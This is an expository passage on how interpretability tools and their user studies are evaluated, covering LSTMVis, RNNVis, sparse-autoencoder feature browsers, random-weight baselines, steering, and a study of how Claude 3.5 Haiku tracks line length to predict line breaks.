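The researchers also replaced each type of internal value with its average at the start of every move. Replacing the cell state lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 21%, and replacing the forget gate lowered it by less than 3%. When they replaced the hidden state, the network solved no puzzles. This network carries most of its memory through the hidden state and the recurrent weights, so a user of LSTMVis who recorded only cell states, as Strobelt and colleagues prefer for text, could have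 missed the most important part.

The researchers then tested connections between channels. When a box has two equally good routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route remains active. The researchers built a puzzle with two such routes, right then down or down then right, and set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. They tested only this one constructed example, but they found the same kind of suppressing weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

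## Judging whether a tool helps its users

The Sokoban researchers could check their labels by editing the network. To find out whether a tool such as LSTMVis generally leads people to correct labels, researchers have to study the people who use it. They can examine whether users can operate the tool, whether users value it, and whether the conclusions users draw with it are true. People can operate a tool well and value it but still be misled, because a clear, attractive display can make a false pattern more convincing.

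### Who LSTMVis is for

Before designing the tool, Strobelt and colleagues met members of a language-processing group and a computational biology group, and identified three kinds of user.

| Role | Work | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | Develops new kinds of network or adapts existing ones | How variants compare and what each has learned |
| Trainer | Applies a known kind of network to a field they know well, such as genetics | How the network learns to handle their problem |
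| End user | Runs a finished network on new data | Why it gave a result, and where things went wrong |

LSTMVis was designed for model architects, then expanded to include trainers after feedback on the first prototype. End users were left for future work. Discussions with deep learning experts led to three goals for the tool: users should be able to form a hypothesis about what the hidden states capture, refine or reject it by looking at similar passages, and compare models and data sets.

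An analyst can do all of this and still be wrong. For example, units that seem to track noun phrases in two networks may respond only to determiners.

The goals also concern what the states contain, not how the network uses them. This limitation would matter most to end users, because a user who asks why a network gave a particular answer is asking what caused it.

### What the usage figures measure

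Before publishing their paper, Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016 with a video, a demo and the source code. They advertised it on social media and reported how people had used it in its first 300 days.

| Figure | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| About 5,600 unique users in the first week | Many people heard about the tool |
| About 19,500 page views after 300 days | The page continued to attract visits |
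| 10% of users tried the demo | A minority were curious enough to try it |
| Most of those used the data sets from the video and went no further | They may have been able to follow an example |
| About 400 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Programmers liked the project |
| Over 95 forks, or personal copies of the code | Some people wanted to adapt or reuse it |

Most of these figures measure interest, which is weak evidence that people value the tool. Social media brought in 49% of the first week's traffic, mainly through sites where the team had advertised. A star takes one click, and people can copy the code without running it. If 10% of the first week's visitors tried the demo, that would be about 560 people. The logs can't show whether those who stopped after the video's examples had seen enough or didn't know what to do next.

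Use of a tool in other people's research is better evidence of its value, because those researchers have to put effort into preparing the data. Besides the work on business process records, Strobelt and colleagues mention a study of vague language in website privacy policies.

The team learned more from feedback than from the figures about whether people could operate the tool. Students who tested the installation helped the team remove a cumbersome step. User comments also suggested that people didn't understand an early display that marked the "on" units in two ways, so the team dropped the duplicate marking.

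None of this measures how often users reached true conclusions. The two faults that the DNA researcher noticed are the closest evidence, because an engineer could check them against the network. But a fair score would also count the times the display led users to suspect a fault that wasn't there.

### Four experts and two networks

Ming and colleagues asked their interviewees which of the two sentiment networks performed better, a question with a right answer. One network was trained on the unbalanced Yelp reviews and the other on the balanced set. They interviewed two machine learning researchers and two graduate students, one at a time. Each person took a guided tour of RNNVis, saw a presentation of the language-model case study, and then explored both networks. All four guessed correctly.

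Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, or 6.25%, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The order in which people saw the two networks could also have helped them guess. Ming and colleagues call the better one the second model, but don't say whether they varied the order. If interviewees tended to assume that the improved version came last, and so each had a 70% chance of guessing right, all four would be right 24% of the time.

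The interviewees probably weren't just guessing, however, because they could explain that they chose the second network for capturing more of the obvious negative words. This is good evidence that they could read the word clouds, but it doesn't establish that clearer word clouds generally indicate a better network. All four relied on the same clue about the same pair of networks, so more interviewees would not have tested the clue any further. Testing it would require many pairs of networks, including some where the worse network has the clearer clouds.

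The study also had no comparison group. People given a plain list of the words that changed each network most might have done just as well, and a table of test accuracies would have answered the question immediately. A harder task would have been to explain why one network was worse without being told that the reviews were imbalanced.

The interviewees also praised the tool. The specialist in sentiment analysis said it was more helpful for debugging than training logs alone. All four said they fully understood the display after the introduction, though one had at first mistaken the memory chips for layers of the network. That mistake is a reason to have people interpret a display as well as ask them whether they understand it. Another interviewee wanted to see the network's predictions alongside the sentence, as in LSTMVis.

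The two experts in the case studies, including the one who noticed the missing negative words, co-wrote the paper and helped design RNNVis. Their findings show what people who know the tool well can do with it. The interviews are better evidence about other users, but they involved only four people and one question.

### Scoring conclusions when the truth is known

To score people's conclusions, researchers need to know the correct answers in advance. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) did so in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, a study of ordinary data exploration, because they generated the data themselves. Their 28 participants, all students who had taken at least introductory statistics, each used an interactive tool with bar charts and heatmaps to explore records about either a shop's customers or people's sleep.

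The researchers took averages and spreads from real data, sorted the attributes into random pairs, and gave each pair a random correlation. A claim that age and income were related was true if they formed a pair; otherwise, any relationship between them in the sample was due to chance. For more complicated claims, such as one about the average age of married customers, they generated 100 million records from the same model and tested the claim on those.

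Each participant received a different data set of 300 or 1,000 records. After a 15-minute tutorial, they had up to 15 minutes to write down "any reliable observations". The researchers excluded a few claims, such as those based on prior knowledge, which left 155. The per-person averages they report give these totals.

| What the participant reported | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship, difference or other pattern | 28 | 91 |
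| No such pattern | 35 | 1 |

Participants reported 119 patterns, of which 91 (76%) were false. Across all claims, 59% were false. The published figure of "over 60%" is the average of each participant's share of false claims, 62.5%.

Participants were almost always right when they reported no pattern, but this was the easier claim to get right. The shop data had 12 attributes, and only six of the 66 possible pairs were related, so someone who called every pair unrelated would have been right 91% of the time. The participants' 24% was probably better than chance, since a pair picked at random had only a 9% chance of being related. This comparison is rough because many claims were about averages, not pairs. An analyst looking for a meaningful unit among 1,300 may face similar odds if such units are rare.

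Zgraggen and colleagues also watched a recording of each session with the participant, using eye-tracking data to work out what the participant had compared. They found 620 comparisons that participants had made but not reported, about 22 per person. An ordinary correction for multiple comparisons would not account for these. When the researchers tested the reported claims on the same data and corrected only for those claims, 11% of the patterns that passed were false. Testing on new data, or also correcting for the unreported comparisons, lowered this to about 5% or 6%.

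The 60% figure may not apply to people who study neural networks. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and they couldn't run statistical tests during the session. All of them used the same tool, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes with a plain table.

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that nobody can call 60% excessive without knowing how harmful a mistake would be. People who are asked only for observations may try to report as many as possible. In their experiment, 180 people recruited online could earn a bonus for good decisions. They saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time, each with data from 20 of a region's 200 shops, and decided which regions were profitable on average. They earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly marking one. The researchers chose this scoring to encourage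 people to keep false discoveries to 25% of the regions they marked.

Participants who saw a density plot, a curve showing how likely each possible average was, had a false discovery rate of 34%. The rate was 39% for those who saw the average with a 50% confidence interval. Participants who saw only the individual shops as dots did worse than a procedure that tested each region separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. Of these 60 people, 39 said they had counted the dots above or below zero, which can mislead because a few large losses can outweigh many small profits.

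Everyone in this experiment had the same incentives, so it can't show how much of the improvement over 60% came from the payments. The three displays are easier to compare, because a different group of 60 people used each one. Like the dots, an LSTMVis match list shows examples without any estimate of how surprising they are. Also showing the share of noun phrases among random ranges of the same length might prevent some false conclusions, and researchers could test this in the same way.

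Sarma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Battle and Heer in which analysts used the commercial tool Tableau to answer specific questions and got at most 25% wrong. This suggests that focused questions lead to fewer mistakes than an open search for anything interesting, though the error rate isn't directly comparable with a false discovery rate.

### Planting a mechanism in a network

Researchers could build a known mechanism into a network and see whether analysts find it, much as Zgraggen and colleagues did with tables of data. The bracket language that Strobelt and colleagues used allows only part of this test. They knew the correct nesting level at every symbol, but training determined how the LSTM stored it, so they had no known answer for what each unit did.

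A researcher could create an LSTM with a known bracket-counting unit by training the network on text without brackets and then adding the unit by hand. The unit's gates stay close to 1, and its candidate value is 0.5 at an opening bracket, −0.5 at a closing one and 0 otherwise. Its cell state is then half the number of open brackets. With one bracket open, its hidden state is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. An output weight of 4 for the closing bracket adds 1.85 to that symbol's score, multiplying its odds by about 6.

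The researcher also adds a decoy, a unit with the same activations as the working unit but no outgoing weights. If no other unit receives any signal from the brackets or from these two units, the network's predictions can depend on earlier brackets only through the working unit. The researcher can confirm this by ablating the working unit before the study begins.

The next step is to randomly assign analysts to LSTMVis or a plain baseline, such as coloured text and a file of activations, and give both groups the same amount of time. The analysts have to say which units vary with open brackets, which ones the network uses to predict a closing bracket, and how confident they are. Someone who doesn't know which tool each analyst used then scores the answers. Some of the networks should contain only the decoy, or nothing, so that analysts who report a mechanism every time get a low score.

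Analysts who have only recordings can't tell the working unit from the decoy, so they answer correctly if they say that the data don't show which one the network uses. An analyst who says that the network uses both has made the mistake that tools of this kind make likely. Adding a third group that can also ablate units would show how much ablation improves people's answers.

This design has weaknesses too. A hand-made unit may be so regular that it stands out from the learned ones, though the researcher could add noise or spread the count over several units. Analysts who find a planted mechanism might still miss one that training produced, especially one that nobody had thought of. The study would also need many more than four people. If 50% of the baseline group and 70% of the LSTMVis group would get a question right, the study would need about 93 people per group, each examining one network,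 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some recent user studies have parts of this design. *Neural Transparency* (2025), for instance, uses random assignment and a control group. Participants wrote instructions for a chatbot, and one group saw a chart of predicted scores for the chatbot's persona before talking to it. The system computed the same scores for the control group but didn't display them. One aim was to find out whether the chart helped people predict the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot's replies can prove such a prediction wrong, so this is a better test than asking whether people liked the chart. However, people can predict behaviour correctly while having a false idea of the mechanism behind it.

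In the user study in *VITAL* (2025), participants saw pictures meant to show what an individual part of an image network responds to, then predicted how covering areas of an image would affect that part's activity. Running the network on the covered image gives the right answer. The study tests whether people understand what activates a part, but not whether they know what role it plays in the network.

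Other studies measure people's impressions. *FaCT* (2025) reports a survey, with 38 complete responses, on how interpretable a network's learned concepts seem. For each of 200 concepts, the researchers prepared two versions of the ten images with the highest activation, one with the important parts of each image marked and one without. No participant saw both versions of the same concept. This is a careful way to compare the two displays, but people may find a concept coherent even if it plays little role in the network, as happened with the random directions in BERT.

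Comparing a new tool with existing ones is a more demanding test than showing people the new tool alone. *NeuroViz* (2026) had 31 graduate students use its own visualisation tool and six existing ones. The students all knew the basics of neural networks, and 61% had used such tools before, so they were closer to architects and trainers than to end users.

Checking people's answers one unit at a time is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which began with 21 participants, people took 25 minutes on average to describe two units learned from an image model's activations and estimate how active they would be on various images. At that rate, 20 units would take each person more than four hours, so a study with planted mechanisms would have to test each person on only a few mechanisms or divide the networks among a larger group.

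## Applying the procedure to transformers and learned features

Most newer tools display transformers, which compute a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so an analyst no longer has one state to plot. A transformer's attention heads can also move information to a token from any earlier one. Most tools record the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 numbers at each of 26 layers. One token produces about 60,000 values, 46 times as many as the hidden state of an LSTM with two layers of 650 units.

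The analyst also has to look at the right token. An LSTM must keep some trace of an opening quotation mark at every step until the quotation closes, but a transformer can leave that information at the mark and retrieve it later. Similarly, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when working with text of a fixed line width, represented that width only at the line breaks. An LSTMVis search would have missed this because it looks for units that stay active over a stretch of text.

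### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A single unit in a transformer, usually called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more properties than it has units if each property has its own direction (a fixed mixture of units) and only a few properties apply to any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give the usual form:

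z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative values to zero or keeps only the k largest values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the difference between x and the rebuilt vector x̂, and either penalises large values in z or limits how many can be nonzero. The transformer's own weights don't change.

In this invented example, two units hold three features. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, so its plot would be hard to read. If only B is on, with a strength of 2, the units have the values (−1, 1.74). The encoder takes the dot product of this vector with each direction and gets about −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. It then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only B, with its strength of about 2.

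If A and B are both on at strength 1, the same encoder finds both, but at half strength. If all three are on equally, they cancel and both units are at zero. The method therefore depends on only a few features being on at once.

Features replaced units in these displays mainly because lists of features are shorter and more specific. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on the 768-number vectors of a model that classifies news articles. Only eight features are active at any token, few enough for a person to read all their labels.

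Because most features are exactly zero, the analyst doesn't need LSTMVis's threshold to decide which ones are on. Instead, whoever trains the autoencoder decides beforehand how many features it has and how many can be on. Showing features instead of units also adds a source of error, because units are part of the network's computation, while features come from a second network that may divide up that computation incorrectly.

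### How features get their labels

The autoencoders that Li and colleagues use have 16,384 features at each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total, which is too many to label by hand. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, which recorded the features' activations on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then labeled each feature based on the passages that activated it most.

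A good label should allow someone to predict where the feature is on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score this, each with a language model as the judge:

- **Simulation:** the judge estimates the feature's activation at each token from the label, and the score depends on how well the estimates correlate with the real activations.
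- **Detection:** the judge decides which passages contain tokens that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens really activate the feature.

Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation. Their score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

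Match lists show only where a pattern is strongest, and labels written from a feature's most active passages have the same weakness. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose top passages are all about the Space Shuttle, but which also responds more weakly to *shuttled* in an article that isn't about space. Another feature's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. If a scoring test also takes its examples from the most active passages, the label "Space Shuttle" can get a perfect score while describing only a small part of what the feature does. The label also depends on which collection of text is used, just as the BERT unit seemed to mean something different in each collection.

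The labelling model can add mistakes. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, from 16 passages per feature. Their prompt put double angle brackets around each activating token. Several of the resulting labels describe the brackets as part of the text, including one for interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The researchers also report a group of features for "placeholder markers" of this form. GPT5-mini was probably describing the highlighting, although some of the original text may have contained such brackets.

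Another of their labels groups file extensions such as *yml*, the *M* in *M.V.P.*, and the words *eyes*, *dry* and *nasal* as short identifier-like tokens. The feature may respond to unrelated things, which is the problem features were meant to solve, but the label makes it sound like a single concept.

Even accurate examples may not be enough to identify a feature. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text they had constructed for the purpose.

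### Finding and comparing features

ConceptViz helps an analyst find candidate features for a concept. The analyst types a word such as *plant*, and the tool compares it with every feature's label, using a model that converts text into vectors and places similar meanings close together. It then ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels each one has. This search doesn't use activations, so it can't find a feature whose label is wrong.

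ConceptViz also helps check the labels of the candidate features it finds. It ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its label, then plots the two rankings against each other. Passages with high activation and low similarity suggest that the label leaves something out. Passages with high similarity and low activation show where the feature should have been active but wasn't, which an LSTMVis match list can't show. The check works best for topics. A feature for commas could have a perfect label and still score badly, because passages with many commas may not resemble a description of commas.

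In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user examined a layer-4 feature with a label about plants. In the plot, the user found a passage that activated the feature strongly but was not very similar to the label. In that passage, *plant* meant a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word itself, with an association to its botanical meaning. A cleaner test would compare the feature's activation on *plant* in both senses with its activation on words like *fern* and *oak*.

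*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool for studying how features relate to each other. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool retrieves features whose labels are similar to those concepts. It then compares the features' directions in the model, so it depends less on the labels than a map of the labels would.

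The tool displays the features on a flat map and as a graph. To build the graph, it draws overlapping balls of a chosen radius around some features until every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. Because the tool measures distances in the original space, the graph can show close neighbours that the flat map has separated. One node, on the border between food and animals, contained features for *sugar*, *honey* and *bee*. In Gemma-2-2b, features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and better separated in deep ones.

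Yan and colleagues show a path through such a graph from computer science to mathematics. Each link means only that two neighbouring balls overlap, so many small steps can connect features that have nothing in common. Comparing this path's length with the lengths of paths between randomly chosen subjects would show whether it is unusual.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler's Concept Explorer helps analysts explore a large set of features without starting from a particular concept. It builds maps at several levels of detail and chooses representative features for the coarser levels by simulating random walks between similar features. Selecting a representative shows the features around it, which let the researchers move from a large group of punctuation features to a rare feature for dashes and list markers. The tool places features by the meaning of their labels, so neighbours have similar descriptions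 but may correspond to unrelated directions in the model. GPT5-mini writes each label from 20 highlighted passages, and if it misread the highlighting in the same way for several features, the tool would group them together even though their labels were wrong.

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer for models that sort text into classes. For each feature, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts how the model classified them. An analyst can then see which features are most common in mistakes, such as technology articles classified as business. These counts link a feature to the model's output more directly than a label does, but Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is still a correlation.

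Rare features can reach the top of such a ranking by chance. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of articles wrong, and a feature unrelated to its mistakes is active in only two articles. The chance that the classifier gets both wrong is 1 in 400. If all 6,144 features were like this, about 15 would have a 100% error rate. SAEfarer displays how often each feature is active, so an analyst can set aside the rarest and check the rest on new articles.

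| Tool | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students looked for a feature for "negative emotions", then explored freely | Average ratings from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | Worked examples by the researchers | No user study |
| Concept Explorer | One worked example by the researchers | No user study |
| SAEfarer | Five Ph.D. students explored a news classifier for 30 minutes | Average usability score of 79 out of 100 |

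Neither user study measured how often people reached true conclusions. Li and colleagues gave all the students the same search task but don't report which features they chose or whether those features passed an independent test. The SAEfarer interviews revealed more about possible errors. Some students couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour by typing in the snippet on the screen, because words outside the snippet had also affected the activation. One student said the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool.

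### Readable features from random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether readable features are evidence that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each autoencoder, they drew 100 features at random, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

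In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smaller models, random weights scored lower and the gap was wider. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with each token replaced by a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary network, the token *nature* enters as the same vector v each time. A layer of random weights W turns v into Wv, a different direction that is also the same each time. An autoencoder can learn that direction, and "the word *nature*" is then an accurate label for it, even though the network has learned nothing. If *nature* has a new vector at every occurrence, no such direction exists.

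Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these single-word features are the easiest to label, so similar scores for trained and random models don't mean that their features are equally interesting. Heap and colleagues' data support this. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features respond to something more abstract than a word. In random models it was usually lower and didn't grow with depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't establish that autoencoders find anything beyond what a random network contains.

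Heap and colleagues also discuss earlier work that did find a difference between trained and random networks. In one-layer transformers, label scores separated trained from random weights well. In models trained on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues argue that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, so a random network can preserve them.

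In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random, which largely fixed in advance which text would activate each feature.

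| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version whose directions could move is a weaker test than the versions with fully fixed parts. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned during training. A good result for that version therefore doesn't mean that random directions are good enough.

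Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. This test is similar to the one with a planted mechanism, but it evaluates the autoencoder instead of the analyst. Evidently an autoencoder can do well on the usual measure while missing most of the true directions, at least when the data consist of such directions.

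As with probes, an analyst using a feature browser can use a copy of the model with random weights as a baseline. If the copy also has a feature for a particular word, that feature needs no further explanation. A feature that depends on context and has no equivalent in the copy is more likely to be something the model learned.

### What steering can show

To steer a model, an analyst adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

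new activations = old activations + strength × direction

ConceptViz users can do this at several strengths and compare the resulting text. In Li and colleagues' plant example, the prompt described a walk through the most beautiful garden in the world. A positive strength added more plants and botanical words to the text, while a negative one shifted it towards the surroundings and the visitor's feelings.

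This corresponds to clamping the sentiment unit and needs the same controls. A prompt about a garden will produce plants under most settings, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with other features at the same strength.

Even a successful steering test with good controls would show only that the direction can influence the output. ConceptViz also lists the words whose scores each direction raises, which it finds by multiplying the direction by the model's output weights. Suppose one unit of a direction adds 0.3 to the score of *plant*. Ignoring later layers, steering at a strength of 10 adds 3, which multiplies the word's odds by about 20. This would happen even if the feature were never on in normal text, so steering has the same problem as a patch that activates a normally silent part of the network.

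Ablating a feature where it is naturally active gives better evidence that the model uses it. The ablation subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from the hidden state. It requires the same controls as ablating a unit, and redundancy poses the same problem.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. The restricted autoencoders did as well as the ordinary one, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the autoencoder found the directions the model uses.

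### How a Claude model predicts line breaks

The 2015 picture showed a cell that tracked line length. Gurnee and colleagues studied line-length tracking in a transformer, and also tested whether the model uses what it tracks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put new ones between words, at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places by the third line. To do this, the model must keep track of how many characters are on the line, even though it receives tokens, and work out the line width and whether the next word will fit.

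Their main example has a line width of 50 characters and a 42-character last line that reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, *aluminum*, would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is *tin*, which fits.

Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features excite or inhibit each other on the way to one prediction, to decide what to test. Features for the width of the previous line and for the current position fed into features for the distance to the edge. The distance features combined with features for the planned word *aluminum* to activate a feature that predicted a line break. Such a graph gives better evidence that the model uses a feature than a list of active features does, because it traces each feature's contribution to the output. But it covers a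 single prompt, and it depends on learned features that reconstruct the activations imperfectly.

The researchers had first tried using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They hadn't known to separate the current position from the line width, or that the width would be found only at the line breaks.

Ten features tracked the position in the line of text. One was on from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the later ones covered wider ranges. Together they traced a curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages, and the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. A user of a feature browser would see ten separate features and have to discover that they form a single scale. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so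 a researcher using only the probe could have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

A curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors. If the model stored the count and the width as plain numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A line with 46 of 50 characters would score 2,300, and one with 60 of 80 would score 4,800, although the second line is much further from its end.

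Now suppose that each number is a point on a circle, with two degrees per character. The dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first moves the count forward by four characters, 46 of 50 and 76 of 80 both score 1, while 60 of 80 scores 0.85. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar with the model's more complicated curve. Several heads use different offsets, because a single offset gives some different numbers of remaining characters the same score. With an offset of 11, for instance, 5 and 17 remaining characters score the same.

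To test whether the model uses the count, they set the part of the activations that contains it to zero at one early layer. As a control, they removed a random part with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere, as expected if the model uses the count for line breaks in particular.

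They also changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one. They repeated this for a range of counts. Making these substitutions in only six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing the estimate of the remaining characters also changed the prediction. Like the edits to the Sokoban network, these substitutions support the label more directly than the ablation does. However, the researchers made them on only one prompt, so they provide less evidence about how reliably the method works across texts.

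A final test changed only the input, so it couldn't push the activations into a state that no text produces. The researchers noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the symbols @@, which mark positions in files that record changes to code. They predicted that these symbols would disturb the count in ordinary prose. Inserting them into the aluminum example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The heads also attended partly to the symbols.

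Any odd insertion might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the line-break prediction were mostly pairs that occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers still don't know how the model determines a line width when the earlier lines have different lengths.
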